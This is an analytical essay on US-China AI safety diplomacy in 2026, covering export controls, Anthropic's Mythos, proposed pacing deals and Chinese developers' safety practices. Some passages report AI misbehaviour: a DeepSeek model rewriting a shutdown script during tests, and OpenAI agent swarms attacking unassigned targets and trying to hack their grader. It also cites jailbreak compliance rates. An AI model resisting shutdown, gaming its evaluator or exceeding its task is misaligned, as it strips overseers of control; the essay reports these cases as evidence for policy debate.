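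Some writers would accept part of the trade. Goldstein and Salib would use the threat of tighter restrictions to get a mutual deal on pacing. MacCarthy and Schonander would let the governments discuss export controls, but only in a separate forum. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would share safety techniques, even though some also make models more capable. He argues that if a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to use it.

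The Trump administration, meanwhile, was letting China buy some of the chips. In return, it asked for a share of the revenue from H200 sales but not for any commitments on AI safety. During the Beijing summit in May 2026, Reuters reported that the United States had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200.

### Talks outside government

Scholars, companies and former officials kept meeting during the two-year halt. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2, or Track 1.5 when serving officials attend in a private capacity. Thorbecke counts a dozen of them between Chinese and Western groups since 2023. One of the oldest channels links Brookings with Tsinghua University in Beijing. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) describes it as a place to explore new issues before the governments have settled their positions.

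Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, whose author attended some of these meetings, reports that the two sides meant different things by "AI safety". Chinese participants mostly talked about existing problems, such as chip restrictions, rules on what models may say, and copyright. The Americans talked about models that might learn to deceive people or act outside human control. Some Chinese experts asked why the United States, which has no general federal law on AI, should lead the discussion. The Americans replied that state laws and older federal rules already covered AI companies. They suggested cooperating on testing, and some wanted both countries to build a shutdown switch into their most advanced systems.

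Some Chinese observers also believed that the United States proposes negotiated limits when its technological lead is small and relies on pressure when its lead is overwhelming. Amodei has predicted the opposite, that a secure lead would let America be more generous. The Cold War evidence is mixed, since the superpowers signed the test ban when the American lead was large and SALT I after the Soviet Union had caught up.

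Anthropic took part in at least two unofficial meetings before the halt. The Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, citing the Financial Times, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and the AI company Cohere met Chinese experts in Geneva in July and October 2023. The experts, from Tsinghua and other state institutions, discussed AI risks with the companies' scientists and policy staff and encouraged more investment in safety research. These meetings partly answer critics who asked why Anthropic had not sought out people in China, though the reports do not mention any Chinese developers.

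Anthropic has no documented role in unofficial dialogues held between the Geneva talks and August 2026. The contacts on record are more distant. Jack Clark, an Anthropic cofounder, said a Chinese laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's. In 2026 a Chinese think tank asked for access to one of Anthropic's models, and Amodei refused.

### How Mythos changed the case for talks

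That model was Claude Mythos Preview. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos had found previously unknown flaws in widely used software and that the company would not release the model to the public. Mythos could also work out how to exploit such flaws, which is often the harder part of an attack. Most of the flaws had not yet been fixed, so Anthropic could not publish the details without helping attackers.

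Anthropic instead gave selected organizations access to Mythos so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own software. The program, Project Glasswing, grew to 150 organizations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Chinese users also benefit when participants repair widely used software. But participants are unlikely to check programs that only Chinese organizations run, and those organizations could not use Mythos to check the programs themselves.

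In Washington, Anthropic's announcement strengthened the case for talking to China. Amodei thought Chinese models might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos, and a US government evaluation put a leading Chinese model about eight months behind the best American ones. If criminals could soon get similar abilities from a Chinese open-weight model, restricting the American one would give only temporary protection. Competition was another reason, according to Geopolitechs, because American companies would lose time to Chinese ones if the US government began reviewing powerful models before release and China did not. On April 24, less than three weeks after the announcement, a Treasury official said AI would be on the agenda when Trump met Xi in May.

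The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) reported in August that Chinese officials feared the United States could use models like Mythos as weapons against China. They also questioned why Anthropic would not let Chinese organizations use the models for normal purposes. American officials, by contrast, mostly talked about terrorists and criminals, whom both governments could work against. Only the United States can rule out an American cyberattack on China, and nobody in Washington was proposing to discuss limits on American hacking.

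Mythos also made Anthropic's customer rules a diplomatic issue. Chinese companies barred from an ordinary Anthropic chatbot can use a local one, but in spring 2026 they had no equivalent of Mythos. Anthropic had a serious reason for refusing them access, since attackers can also use a model that helps defenders find flaws. The decision stopped being entirely Anthropic's on June 12, when the US government restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic had released three days earlier. The government later lifted the controls on Fable 5 but kept Mythos 5 restricted to approved American users.

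Relations over AI worsened in July. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that rivaled some of the best American ones, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions on developers that stole American intellectual property. Chinese officials began preparing possible responses, including sanctions on American AI companies, but had no immediate plans to act against Anthropic. They still wanted the planned talks to go ahead and to be "win-win".

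China had also started to do more about extreme risks by then. Thorbecke cites a report by the research group Concordia AI, which found that Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on frontier AI safety rose about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Chinese companies had made less progress. Only five of ten leading developers had published safety test results with any model they released over the previous year.

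### The agreement in Beijing

Trump and Xi met in Beijing on May 14, 2026. David Lawder reported for Reuters that the two sides planned a protocol to keep criminals and terrorists from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said China was willing to talk because the United States was ahead, and that he doubted there would be any talks if China were leading. That may be part of the reason, but fear of Mythos could explain China's willingness equally well. He also said the United States would write its own practices and values into the safeguards and then spread them around the world, which suggests he did not see the talks as a negotiation between equals.

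The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the summit's achievements, published three days later, covers 200 Boeing aircraft, rare earths, beef and poultry, but not AI. China formally confirmed on May 19 that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). A Foreign Ministry spokesperson spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance, but gave no date or agenda for the dialogue.

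### Agendas for the resumed talks

MacCarthy and Schonander make the narrowest of the main proposals. They want regular meetings at which experts compare how they test models for a short list of dangers, including cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and failures that could damage critical infrastructure. Neither side would give anything up in return for action by the other. Following Sheehan, they call this working in parallel. They would leave out export controls, Chinese access to American models and restrictions on open-weight models, and discuss "red lines" only after the two sides had built some trust.

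Singer also wants to begin with testing. He says the two sides could discuss how to organize teams that try to make a model misbehave, but should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology, or the particular prompts that make models reveal sensitive data. The R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* also supports talks but warns against signing anything, because formal limits can hurt a country that keeps them and help one that does not.

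Parallel work can help each government do what it already wants to do, as the nuclear statement did, but it cannot produce a slowdown that neither country would accept alone. Under Amodei's plan, American companies would eventually need China to agree to such a slowdown.

The Center for American Progress would raise the subject at once. It wanted American officials to begin by briefing their Chinese counterparts on the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked another company, and then to ask directly whether China was open to ways of pacing AI development. It proposed that the two governments:

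- set up an emergency line for urgent AI safety problems, close to what the White House moved to create that September
- define the kind of security threat that would justify slowing down
- create a working group on pacing and set a date for its next meeting
- declare that research on keeping AI under control should be public
- have Trump and Xi issue a joint statement on loss of control

The think tank argues that China's leaders have a selfish reason to listen, because an AI that caused chaos in the country could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It suspects they fear a reckless American company more than their own companies. The proposal to publish research is harder to judge. The think tank says that control techniques give nobody a lasting advantage, and that the United States might benefit from sharing them even if China shared nothing. But a model that reliably does what its users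 want is also a better product and a better weapon, so some of this research would fail Sheehan's test.

Chris McGuire, who worked on AI policy toward China in the Biden administration, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not negotiate honestly about AI safety unless the United States combines a narrow dialogue with "maximum pressure" through export controls. As MacCarthy and Schonander describe his plan, the eventual agreements would place "some constraints" on China's development of AI and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities.

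The Soviets refused such unequal limits in the ABM talks. McGuire could answer that pressure might work better now because China depends more on American chips than the Soviet Union did on American electronics. But ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* observes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating from behind, and predicts that it will treat AI the same way. If that is right, more pressure would make China work harder on its own chips and delay the agreement.

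McGuire agrees with MacCarthy and Schonander that the safety talks themselves should not cover export controls, and the Center for American Progress warns against letting export controls dominate the meeting. These limits would avoid a repeat of Geneva but give China less reason to attend. Chinese officials complained about chip controls in 2024 and about access to Mythos in 2026, and none of these agendas offers changes on either issue.

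The argument for talks that works best in Washington could cause trouble in Beijing. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes former American officials who say a dialogue would give the United States valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. According to Geopolitechs, some Chinese experts already worry that joint testing would be a way to collect intelligence on Chinese companies. The same problem made arms inspections hard to agree on during the Cold War.

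### China's own proposals

China prefers to settle the rules for AI in organizations with many members. In 2023 it launched a Global AI Governance Initiative to make AI more secure, controllable and fair. Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reported that a Foreign Ministry spokesperson repeated the idea in June while announcing a July meeting on AI governance in Shanghai. That month, Xi opened the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new international body China had proposed. He called for AI to stay "always under human control" and for openness, which many observers took to mean support for open-weight models. He also criticized governments that stretch the idea of national security too far, an apparent reference to American export controls.

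These proposals serve China's interests by giving it a leading role and casting the United States as the country that keeps technology to itself. They also make an exclusive deal with Washington awkward, because China presents itself as a voice for developing countries and does not want to be seen excluding them. American officials have tended to prefer groups of allies. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* notes that leaders invited executives from Anthropic and other AI companies to the G7 summit in France in June. Participants at the summit floated a US-led coalition to shape AI rules, an idea closer to Amodei's entente strategy than to anything China has proposed.

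Chinese analysts are also wary of a deal with Washington because they doubt that an American promise would survive a change of president or a hostile Congress. A recent example is the Geneva talks, which lapsed under the next administration.

At the end of August, with talks expected before Xi's visit to the United States on September 24, China made its terms clearer through a message on a social media account linked to the state broadcaster CCTV (Bloomberg, *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue*, 2026). The message was not an official statement, but observers widely read it as a signal of China's conditions. It asked the United States to apply any rules to its own companies first, by investigating companies like Anthropic and subjecting them to outside audits. The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met this condition already. That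 is generous, because the audits it cites are required only by an Illinois law and do not begin until 2028, and the federal government's framework for reviewing new models was still secret.

The other condition was that the two sides distinguish a "genuine security threat" from "merely technological competition". The Center for American Progress considers this a sensible starting point, and it probably is for a danger like loss of control. The distinction would be much harder to apply to chips, because China regards the export controls as competition presented as security policy, while Anthropic defends them by arguing that Chinese progress in AI is itself a security threat.

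## The May 2026 claim that a large American lead makes cooperation easier

On May 14, 2026, the day Trump and Xi met in Beijing, Anthropic published *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership*, the policy paper that set its target of a 12- to 24-month lead. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* treated the timing as deliberate. Anthropic writes in the paper that the prospects for productive engagement with China on safety "are best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". If true, this would largely reconcile Anthropic's two positions on China, because Washington would improve the chances of future talks whenever it tightened export controls.

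### Two versions of 2028

In the future Anthropic hopes for, American policymakers tighten the controls and curb distillation. By 2028 every frontier developer is American, US models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. When an American company makes an advance as large as Mythos, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Most of the world runs on American AI, and Chinese companies sell little outside a few autocracies. Anthropic expects this to attract more allies, who would help extend the lead, and to give Washington "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, strategic competition and trade.

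In the paper's pessimistic scenario, the United States leaves loopholes in the controls or relaxes them, and Chinese models are only a few months behind American ones. China benefits more from AI than the United States does, despite having slightly worse models, because its companies and armed forces adopt the technology faster. Chinese hackers break into more critical infrastructure, and Huawei and Alibaba run cheap data centers across poorer countries.

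To bring about the better future, Anthropic asks policymakers to:

- stop chip smuggling, Chinese use of restricted chips in foreign data centers, and sales of chipmaking equipment that the controls still miss
- restrict Chinese access to American models, make clear in law that unauthorized distillation is illegal, and help American companies share information about it
- promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese companies cannot gain a foothold abroad

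None of these requests concerns talks with China. Anthropic devotes six sentences to the subject. It supports dialogue with AI experts in China "when possible" and says some risks require the two countries to engage with each other, but it does not name a topic for the talks or anything the United States might offer. Even so, it proposes more than Chhabra did to the Senate five months earlier.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compared the paper to religious dogma in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He objects that Anthropic considers only two futures and keeps moving its deadline. In January 2025 Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans by 2026 or 2027, and the deadline is now 2028. In his research on earlier technologies such as electricity, Ding found that armies took decades to absorb them. If AI takes ten years or more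 to change the balance of power, a short delay for China matters less, and the long-term drawback of the controls, a Chinese chip industry that no longer needs American suppliers, matters more.

Ding is probably too confident that AI will spread slowly. Anthropic reports that Firefox's developers used Mythos to fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Armies will adopt AI more slowly than software companies, but few past technologies have spread through any industry that fast. His complaint about the two scenarios is harder to answer. The United States could, for example, hold a nine-month lead while keeping to a narrow agreement with China on biological weapons. Anthropic does not consider whether that would be a good result.

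### From six months to two years

In May, Anthropic put the American lead at "at least several months". In June, Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that David Sacks, until recently the White House's chief adviser on AI, estimated it at six to nine months, while Stanford's AI Index suggested that Chinese models had largely erased it. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that an open-weight model released on June 16 by the Beijing company Z.ai was about as capable overall as one that OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cybersecurity, the Z.ai model matched a four-month-old Anthropic model. To meet Anthropic's target, the lead would therefore have to at least double, and perhaps quadruple, within about two years.

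Chips are supposed to make this possible. Anthropic cites a study estimating that the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector, but only if Washington strengthened its restrictions. The Institute for Progress puts the American advantage in chips made in 2026 at 21 to 49 times, assuming no exports to China and no smuggling. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* puts China's share of the world's AI compute at about 15% and the share outside both countries at 10%, which leaves the United States with five times as much as China. Some of the difference comes from what each group counts. The American advantage is larger in new chips than in all chips in use, since Chinese companies already have many American chips.

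A simple calculation shows how an 11-fold advantage relates to a lead in months. Suppose both countries use their chips equally well, and that more chips and better algorithms together multiply each country's effective compute by g every year. China then reaches any given level of capability later than the United States by

log 11 / log g years

The delay is 12 months if g is 11 and 24 months if g is 3.3. But if AI sped up research enough to raise g to 100, the same 11-fold advantage would produce a delay of only about six months. Anthropic would reply that the advantage itself grows in that case, because the country with more chips can run more experiments and so finds better algorithms first. Whether it does depends on how well American companies keep their discoveries secret.

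### Leverage, caution and norms

Anthropic does not explicitly say why a large lead would make engagement easier, but the paper contains three possible reasons: the United States would have leverage over Beijing, Americans would have room to be more careful, and democracies would set the norms for everyone.

China wants American chips, access to American models and customers abroad, and it would want them more if it were further behind. But the United States can use them as leverage only if it is willing to trade some of them for an agreement. Anthropic asks for tighter controls without naming anything China could do to have them relaxed. A Chinese official who read the paper would have no reason to think that a safety agreement would get China more chips. Goldstein and Salib's proposal to throttle China's progress until it accepts a mutual deal is harsher, but it at least gives Beijing a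 way to end the pressure.

The paper's argument about caution is the one Amodei made to ChinaTalk in 2025, that close competition discourages safety work. It may well be true, but it concerns what Americans would do on their own, without needing Beijing's agreement. Ding doubts that a large lead is safer and quotes *Racing to the Precipice* in support, but the sentence he quotes is about adding teams to a race. In that paper's model, when teams know each other's capabilities, a bigger gap between the top two makes the leader more careful. Ding makes a better point in ChinAI, that tighter chip controls will undermine cooperation, especially if the two governments later want to use features built into chips to check compliance.

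As for norms, Anthropic says that building a lead "responsibly" increases its ability to influence AI safety in China. A company at the frontier gets more attention for its safety methods, but it does not obviously need to be a year or two ahead. By Amodei's account, other American companies, Anthropic's closest competitors, adopted policies like its responsible scaling policy within months. Anthropic could publish its methods for Chinese developers whatever the size of the lead, and Amodei once said he would be happy for DeepSeek to copy them.

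### Who gains from signing

An example with invented numbers shows how a lead affects each country's reasons to sign an agreement to slow down. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 100 to either country and losing is worth nothing. If they race, there is a 30% chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. If they slow down together, the chance falls to 10%. The United States has a 50% chance of winning if the two are level, 70% if it is 12 months ahead, and 90% if 24 months ahead.

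With a 12-month lead, racing is worth 49 to the United States (70% of 100, reduced by the 30% risk of disaster) and 21 to China. A joint slowdown on equal terms would give each country an even chance of coming out ahead, worth 45 to each. A slowdown that froze the American lead would leave the odds as they were, and would be worth 63 to the United States and 27 to China. The table shows how much each side gains by signing instead of racing.

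| American lead | Value of racing (US / China) | Gain from equal terms (US / China) | Gain from freezing the lead (US / China) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35 / 35 | +10 / +10 | +10 / +10 |
| 12 months | 49 / 21 | −4 / +24 | +14 / +6 |
| 24 months | 63 / 7 | −18 / +38 | +18 / +2 |

As the lead widens, China becomes more eager for equal terms, and the United States stops wanting them. The United States becomes more eager for terms that freeze its lead, but China's gain from those terms shrinks almost to nothing, and China would refuse them if inspections exposed secrets worth more than 2 to it. The Soviet Union similarly rejected the Baruch Plan in 1946 and signed SALT I only after it had nearly caught up with the United States.

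With no American lead, both sides gain from a deal that gives China a 39–61% chance of coming out ahead. That range falls to 23–46% with a 12-month lead and 8–30% with a 24-month lead, but stays about 22 percentage points wide. In this example, a lead gets the United States better terms without making a deal more likely. Elsewhere in the paper, Anthropic makes the narrower claim that a lead improves the terms, calling it a prerequisite for "favorable terms" with authoritarian states.

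In the example, a larger lead gives the United States leverage if it keeps its offer fixed. Suppose it has a 12-month lead and proposes a deal that gives China a 25% chance of coming out ahead. China would gain only 1.5 by signing and might well refuse. If the United States then tightened its controls until it was 24 months ahead and repeated the same offer, China would gain 15.5. But the American gain would fall from 18.5 to 4.5, and many people in Washington would ask why a country so far ahead should still offer the old terms. China would have to worry about this before negotiating.

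If a 24-month lead let American companies be careful enough to cut the risk of disaster in a race from 30% to 15%, the two countries' combined gain from a deal would fall from 20 to 5. Racing would be safer, but both governments would have less reason to negotiate. The more a lead improved safety in this way, the less it could encourage cooperation.

The example assigns losing a value of zero, but China's leaders may see it as worse than that. Brundage and Werner warned in 2025 that if Beijing came to see American leadership in AI as a threat to the Communist Party's rule, it might cut corners on safety or even go to war. They recommended reassuring Beijing that the United States did not intend to destabilize it. That advice is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's preferred scenario, in which the world's best AI systems make it harder for authoritarian states to violate their citizens' rights.

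### Safety practice in Chinese companies

Anthropic cites weak safety practices in China as a reason a close race would be dangerous. It writes that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety test results, and none had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also cites a CAISI test of DeepSeek's R1-0528 model using a common jailbreak, a way of phrasing requests to get around a model's safeguards. The model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models.

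Chinese AI companies still rarely publish safety test results. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which covered 857 models released by nine Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. The companies had published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine by the time of release. The share is higher when counted by company, since a company qualifies with one published test. Concordia AI's count for the year to mid-2026 was five in ten companies, about twice the share that Anthropic reported for 2025, though the lists of companies differ.

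Some testing also happens out of public view. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* discusses tests by CAICT, a research institute linked to the Chinese state. CAICT found serious risks in Chinese models but left most of the companies' names out of its results. Chinese officials may therefore know a good deal that foreigners, including American negotiators, do not.

Companies outside China also have poor safety practices. The *AI Safety Index* (2025) comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that Max Tegmark cofounded. The experts who graded companies for it praised China's binding rules on labeling AI content and reporting incidents, which they thought made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones on some measures. In the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic earned the highest grade, while DeepSeek failed, as did the American company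 xAI and the French company Mistral. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* noted in October 2025 that no Chinese company had fulfilled the voluntary safety commitments it had signed at a summit in Seoul, but that compliance was patchy everywhere.

The 94% figure is now out of date for at least one leading Chinese developer. CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests about hacking, and the model refused most of them even when the testers used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. But it never refused on ten tasks that involved building working attacks on software, where the requests stated no malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions much more often than American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Because Z.ai released the weights, anyone who runs the model can remove its refusals.

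DeepSeek has improved too. It commissioned Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), agreeing the fee in advance and giving up any power to change the findings. Concordia found the model much safer than its predecessor and less capable of doing serious harm than the best open or closed models. Its protection against determined attackers was still weak. When testers adapted their jailbreaks to the model, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. External guardrails, such as filters that a company runs alongside the model, recovered 18 to 47 of those points, but these guardrails are not included when people download the model.

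Concordia also tested for loss of control. In 40% of the relevant trials without guardrails and 12% of those with them, the model rewrote a script that would have shut it down. Concordia urges caution about these numbers because the model often showed signs of recognizing that it was being tested. In May 2026, Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across Chinese and foreign models, while safety against loss of control had stagnated. That is discouraging for Amodei, who in 2025 had named loss of control as a possible subject for cooperation with China.

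On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risk. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). A longer Chinese article by the same reporter, Liu's *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (2026), explains how the policy works. DeepSeek compares each new model with existing ones in every risk area. If the model is weaker than the best open-weight model, DeepSeek can release its weights after ordinary safety tests. If it is at least as strong as the best open-weight model, an ethics committee must approve the release. If it matches the best closed models, DeepSeek must also document a sufficient margin of safety before release.

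This policy is some evidence that Chinese developers adopt foreign safety norms, since American companies have published similar policies for years. But DeepSeek adopted it when the American lead was only months, well short of Anthropic's target. The policy's strictest requirement also depends on how capable the best closed models are. If American companies pulled two years ahead, fewer DeepSeek models would match those models, and DeepSeek would have to document a safety margin less often.

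Anthropic's evidence on Chinese safety practice therefore supports only part of its argument. Chinese developers are still less careful than the best American ones, which is a good reason to worry about what they might build. But Anthropic also says close competition discourages safety work, and in 2026 Z.ai and DeepSeek improved their safeguards against misuse while China stayed close behind. Regulation, experience and alarm over Mythos may all have contributed, so the improvement does not prove that competition is harmless, but it suggests that Chinese developers can improve without first falling further behind.

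### Postponing parity

A year before Anthropic's paper appeared, Brundage and Werner argued that export controls were "only postponing the inevitable". They accepted that the controls had slowed China, but wrote that it had more than enough skilled engineers and that Washington could not forever keep it from getting more computing power. They also expected ten times as much compute to make a model much less than ten times better. They thought that if Beijing decided its survival depended on AI, it could build a huge data center much faster than the United States could. They rejected Amodei's hope that only the United States and its allies would have very advanced AI, and concluded that Washington should compete and cooperate at the same time.

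Anthropic replies to such arguments without naming Brundage and Werner. It accepts that Chinese developers have found ways to use fewer chips, but says these have not made up for the shortage, since finding them takes compute too. Chinese chipmakers also cannot buy the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits, or make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need.

Independent estimates mostly support Anthropic on chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that Huawei's output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, while the best American chips go from about five times as powerful as Huawei's to 17 times. In June 2026 testimony, David Feith cited an even lower estimate of Huawei's production. AI Futures Project expects China's share of the world's compute to stay about the same through 2027, even allowing for continued smuggling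 and more Chinese production. It also estimates that export controls make compute about 60% more expensive for Chinese companies.

But Brundage and Werner predicted that China would have very powerful AI even if American AI remained better, and a wide gap in chips does not prevent that. The compute needed to reach a particular dangerous ability falls as algorithms improve, so a country with a tenth of the chips still reaches it, but later. In Anthropic's own best case, China matches the American models of 2028 in 2029 or 2030. If those models could help someone make a biological weapon, the lead would give the world one or two years to prepare.

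Those years could be valuable, and Anthropic can fairly say that delay is the purpose of the controls. But the United States has the most to offer while its lead lasts, and the Cold War negotiations took a long time, so the delay is also a reason to start talks early.

### *Policy on the AI Exponential*

A month after the paper, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay on what he thought governments should do about AI, most of it about domestic policy. He wanted the most powerful models to be independently tested for four dangers, including loss of control, and he wanted government to have the power to block unsafe releases, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He said it was time for binding rules because Mythos had shown that the risks were already here.

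In the last part of the essay, on foreign policy, Amodei gives a more detailed version of the 2024 entente strategy. A coalition of democracies would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely among its members and deny them to adversaries. Members would also coordinate their safety rules, share AI's economic benefits and defend one another against attacks that use AI. He writes that "ideally, the entire world would eventually join," and that if it did not, the democracies would be in the strongest position to "contain and outcompete" repressive governments.

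Amodei names China only once in the essay, when he credits export controls with much of the American lead and calls for tighter ones. He does not mention talks between Washington and Beijing, though Trump and Xi had agreed to a dialogue on AI only weeks earlier, and the essay has no equivalent of the paper's six sentences about dialogue. Under his proposal, international coordination on biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control would take place within the coalition.

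China could in principle join the coalition, which would accept countries that are "less naturally aligned" if they met its standards. But members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt legal safeguards against it. Amodei says every member would keep full authority over its own affairs, yet the Communist Party could not meet these requirements without changing how it governs. A government that will not change its political system can still agree to test whether its models could help people make biological weapons, but the essay proposes no separate arrangement for such testing.

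Amodei also argues that a lead matters a great deal, writing that a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind could be like Second World War marines facing medieval swordsmen. If Chinese leaders believe this, a joint slowdown that froze a 24-month American lead would look to them like a promise to remain at a severe military disadvantage, since 24 months is two-thirds of the gap in his comparison.

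## The September 2026 call to slow down and its reception in the West

On September 12, 2026, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking AI companies, including Anthropic, to improve their models more slowly. In January he had called a substantial slowdown untenable. He now wanted one and thought China would eventually have to take part, but he also asked the US government to restrict China's access to chips to widen the American lead.

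### What led to the essay

Amodei writes that two things changed his mind. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and Amodei feared that it could outpace developers' ability to understand and control what they were making.

The other was the July incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task by itself over many steps. According to Amodei, a swarm of these agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and that were unrelated to their task. Some agents sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed, and the swarm tried to hack the "grader" that evaluated its performance.

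The attack injured nobody and did little economic damage. Amodei worries that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults might take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He adds that similar but less severe incidents have happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

Leicht and Singer report in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (2026) that by mid-September nearly 1,400 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement calling for "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories wanted the means to slow down, which commits a company to much less than an actual slowdown.

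Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, went further when he resigned from Anthropic on September 8. He wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post had more than 170 million views within about a week, according to *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about what the staff believed. Hubinger put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10% and said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

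Amodei's essay appeared four days after Coxon resigned. He does not list the resignation among his reasons, but Shultz thinks the essay reached a larger audience than Amodei's earlier ones because the public was already worried. Three of Amodei's main competitors endorsed it the same day. Elon Musk, who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right." Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace frontier development, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said the direction was correct but the details needed work. None of them said how much his company would slow down.

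### The three steps

Amodei's first step is to put outside evaluators inside every frontier company. They would check that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trained them. He calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to it without waiting for anyone else and asked governments to require it of other companies. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a reply in which Altman promised the same for OpenAI.

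In the second step, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast capabilities may advance without checks. Competition law generally discourages rival companies from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei says some of this coordination would need government support.

Somebody would also have to define what the companies were limiting. Leicht, interviewed with Singer by the Carnegie Endowment, lists three possibilities: how capable the models are, how companies use their computing power, and how they divide resources between running current models and developing new ones. A company that promised to use less computing power for training could still advance quickly by finding better algorithms, and one that promised to stop at a certain level of capability might not know it had reached that level until it had trained the model.

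In the third, global step, the United States and other democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance. Amodei acknowledges that pacing AI development worldwide would require cooperation with China, and he mentions the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union. That precedent does not fit his other demands very well, because the Soviet Union signed SALT I only after it had nearly caught up with the United States.

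Amodei says the three steps do not have to happen strictly in order, so the United States could open talks with China before American companies agree on anything. His summary of the third step includes nothing the United States might offer China in return for slowing down.

### What Amodei asked Washington to do about China

The essay's demands on Washington are much more specific than its plan for talks. Amodei wants the United States to stop selling powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling, remote access and unauthorized distillation. He also wants AI companies to improve their security. Each measure would block a different way for a Chinese developer to catch up.

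Amodei says such measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years" if the companies and the government carried them out well. He considers this period the most important one for AI's effect on world politics. The passage appears in *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), a hostile report from the Chinese state newspaper People's Daily.

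Smuggling is still a large problem. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America's AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies and the Chinese military hold $10 billion worth of restricted Nvidia chips. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told Congress at the start of December that his company had broken no trade laws. The same article says the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access in November, so Washington has since acted on at least one of the subjects Amodei raised.

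Nvidia also has influential supporters in Washington. Its board fired Huang in November and reinstated him 11 days later, citing input from senior levels of the US government. President Trump said he had felt strongly that Huang should come back. Amodei is asking for strict limits on chip sales from an administration that is close to the biggest seller.

To justify the restrictions, Amodei warns that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world", a view he says he shares with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. He fears that Chinese developers might lose control of their systems or, if they kept control, that China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He would therefore limit any American slowdown to the length of America's lead over China, although he thinks more time would make American systems safer.

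### What changed and what did not

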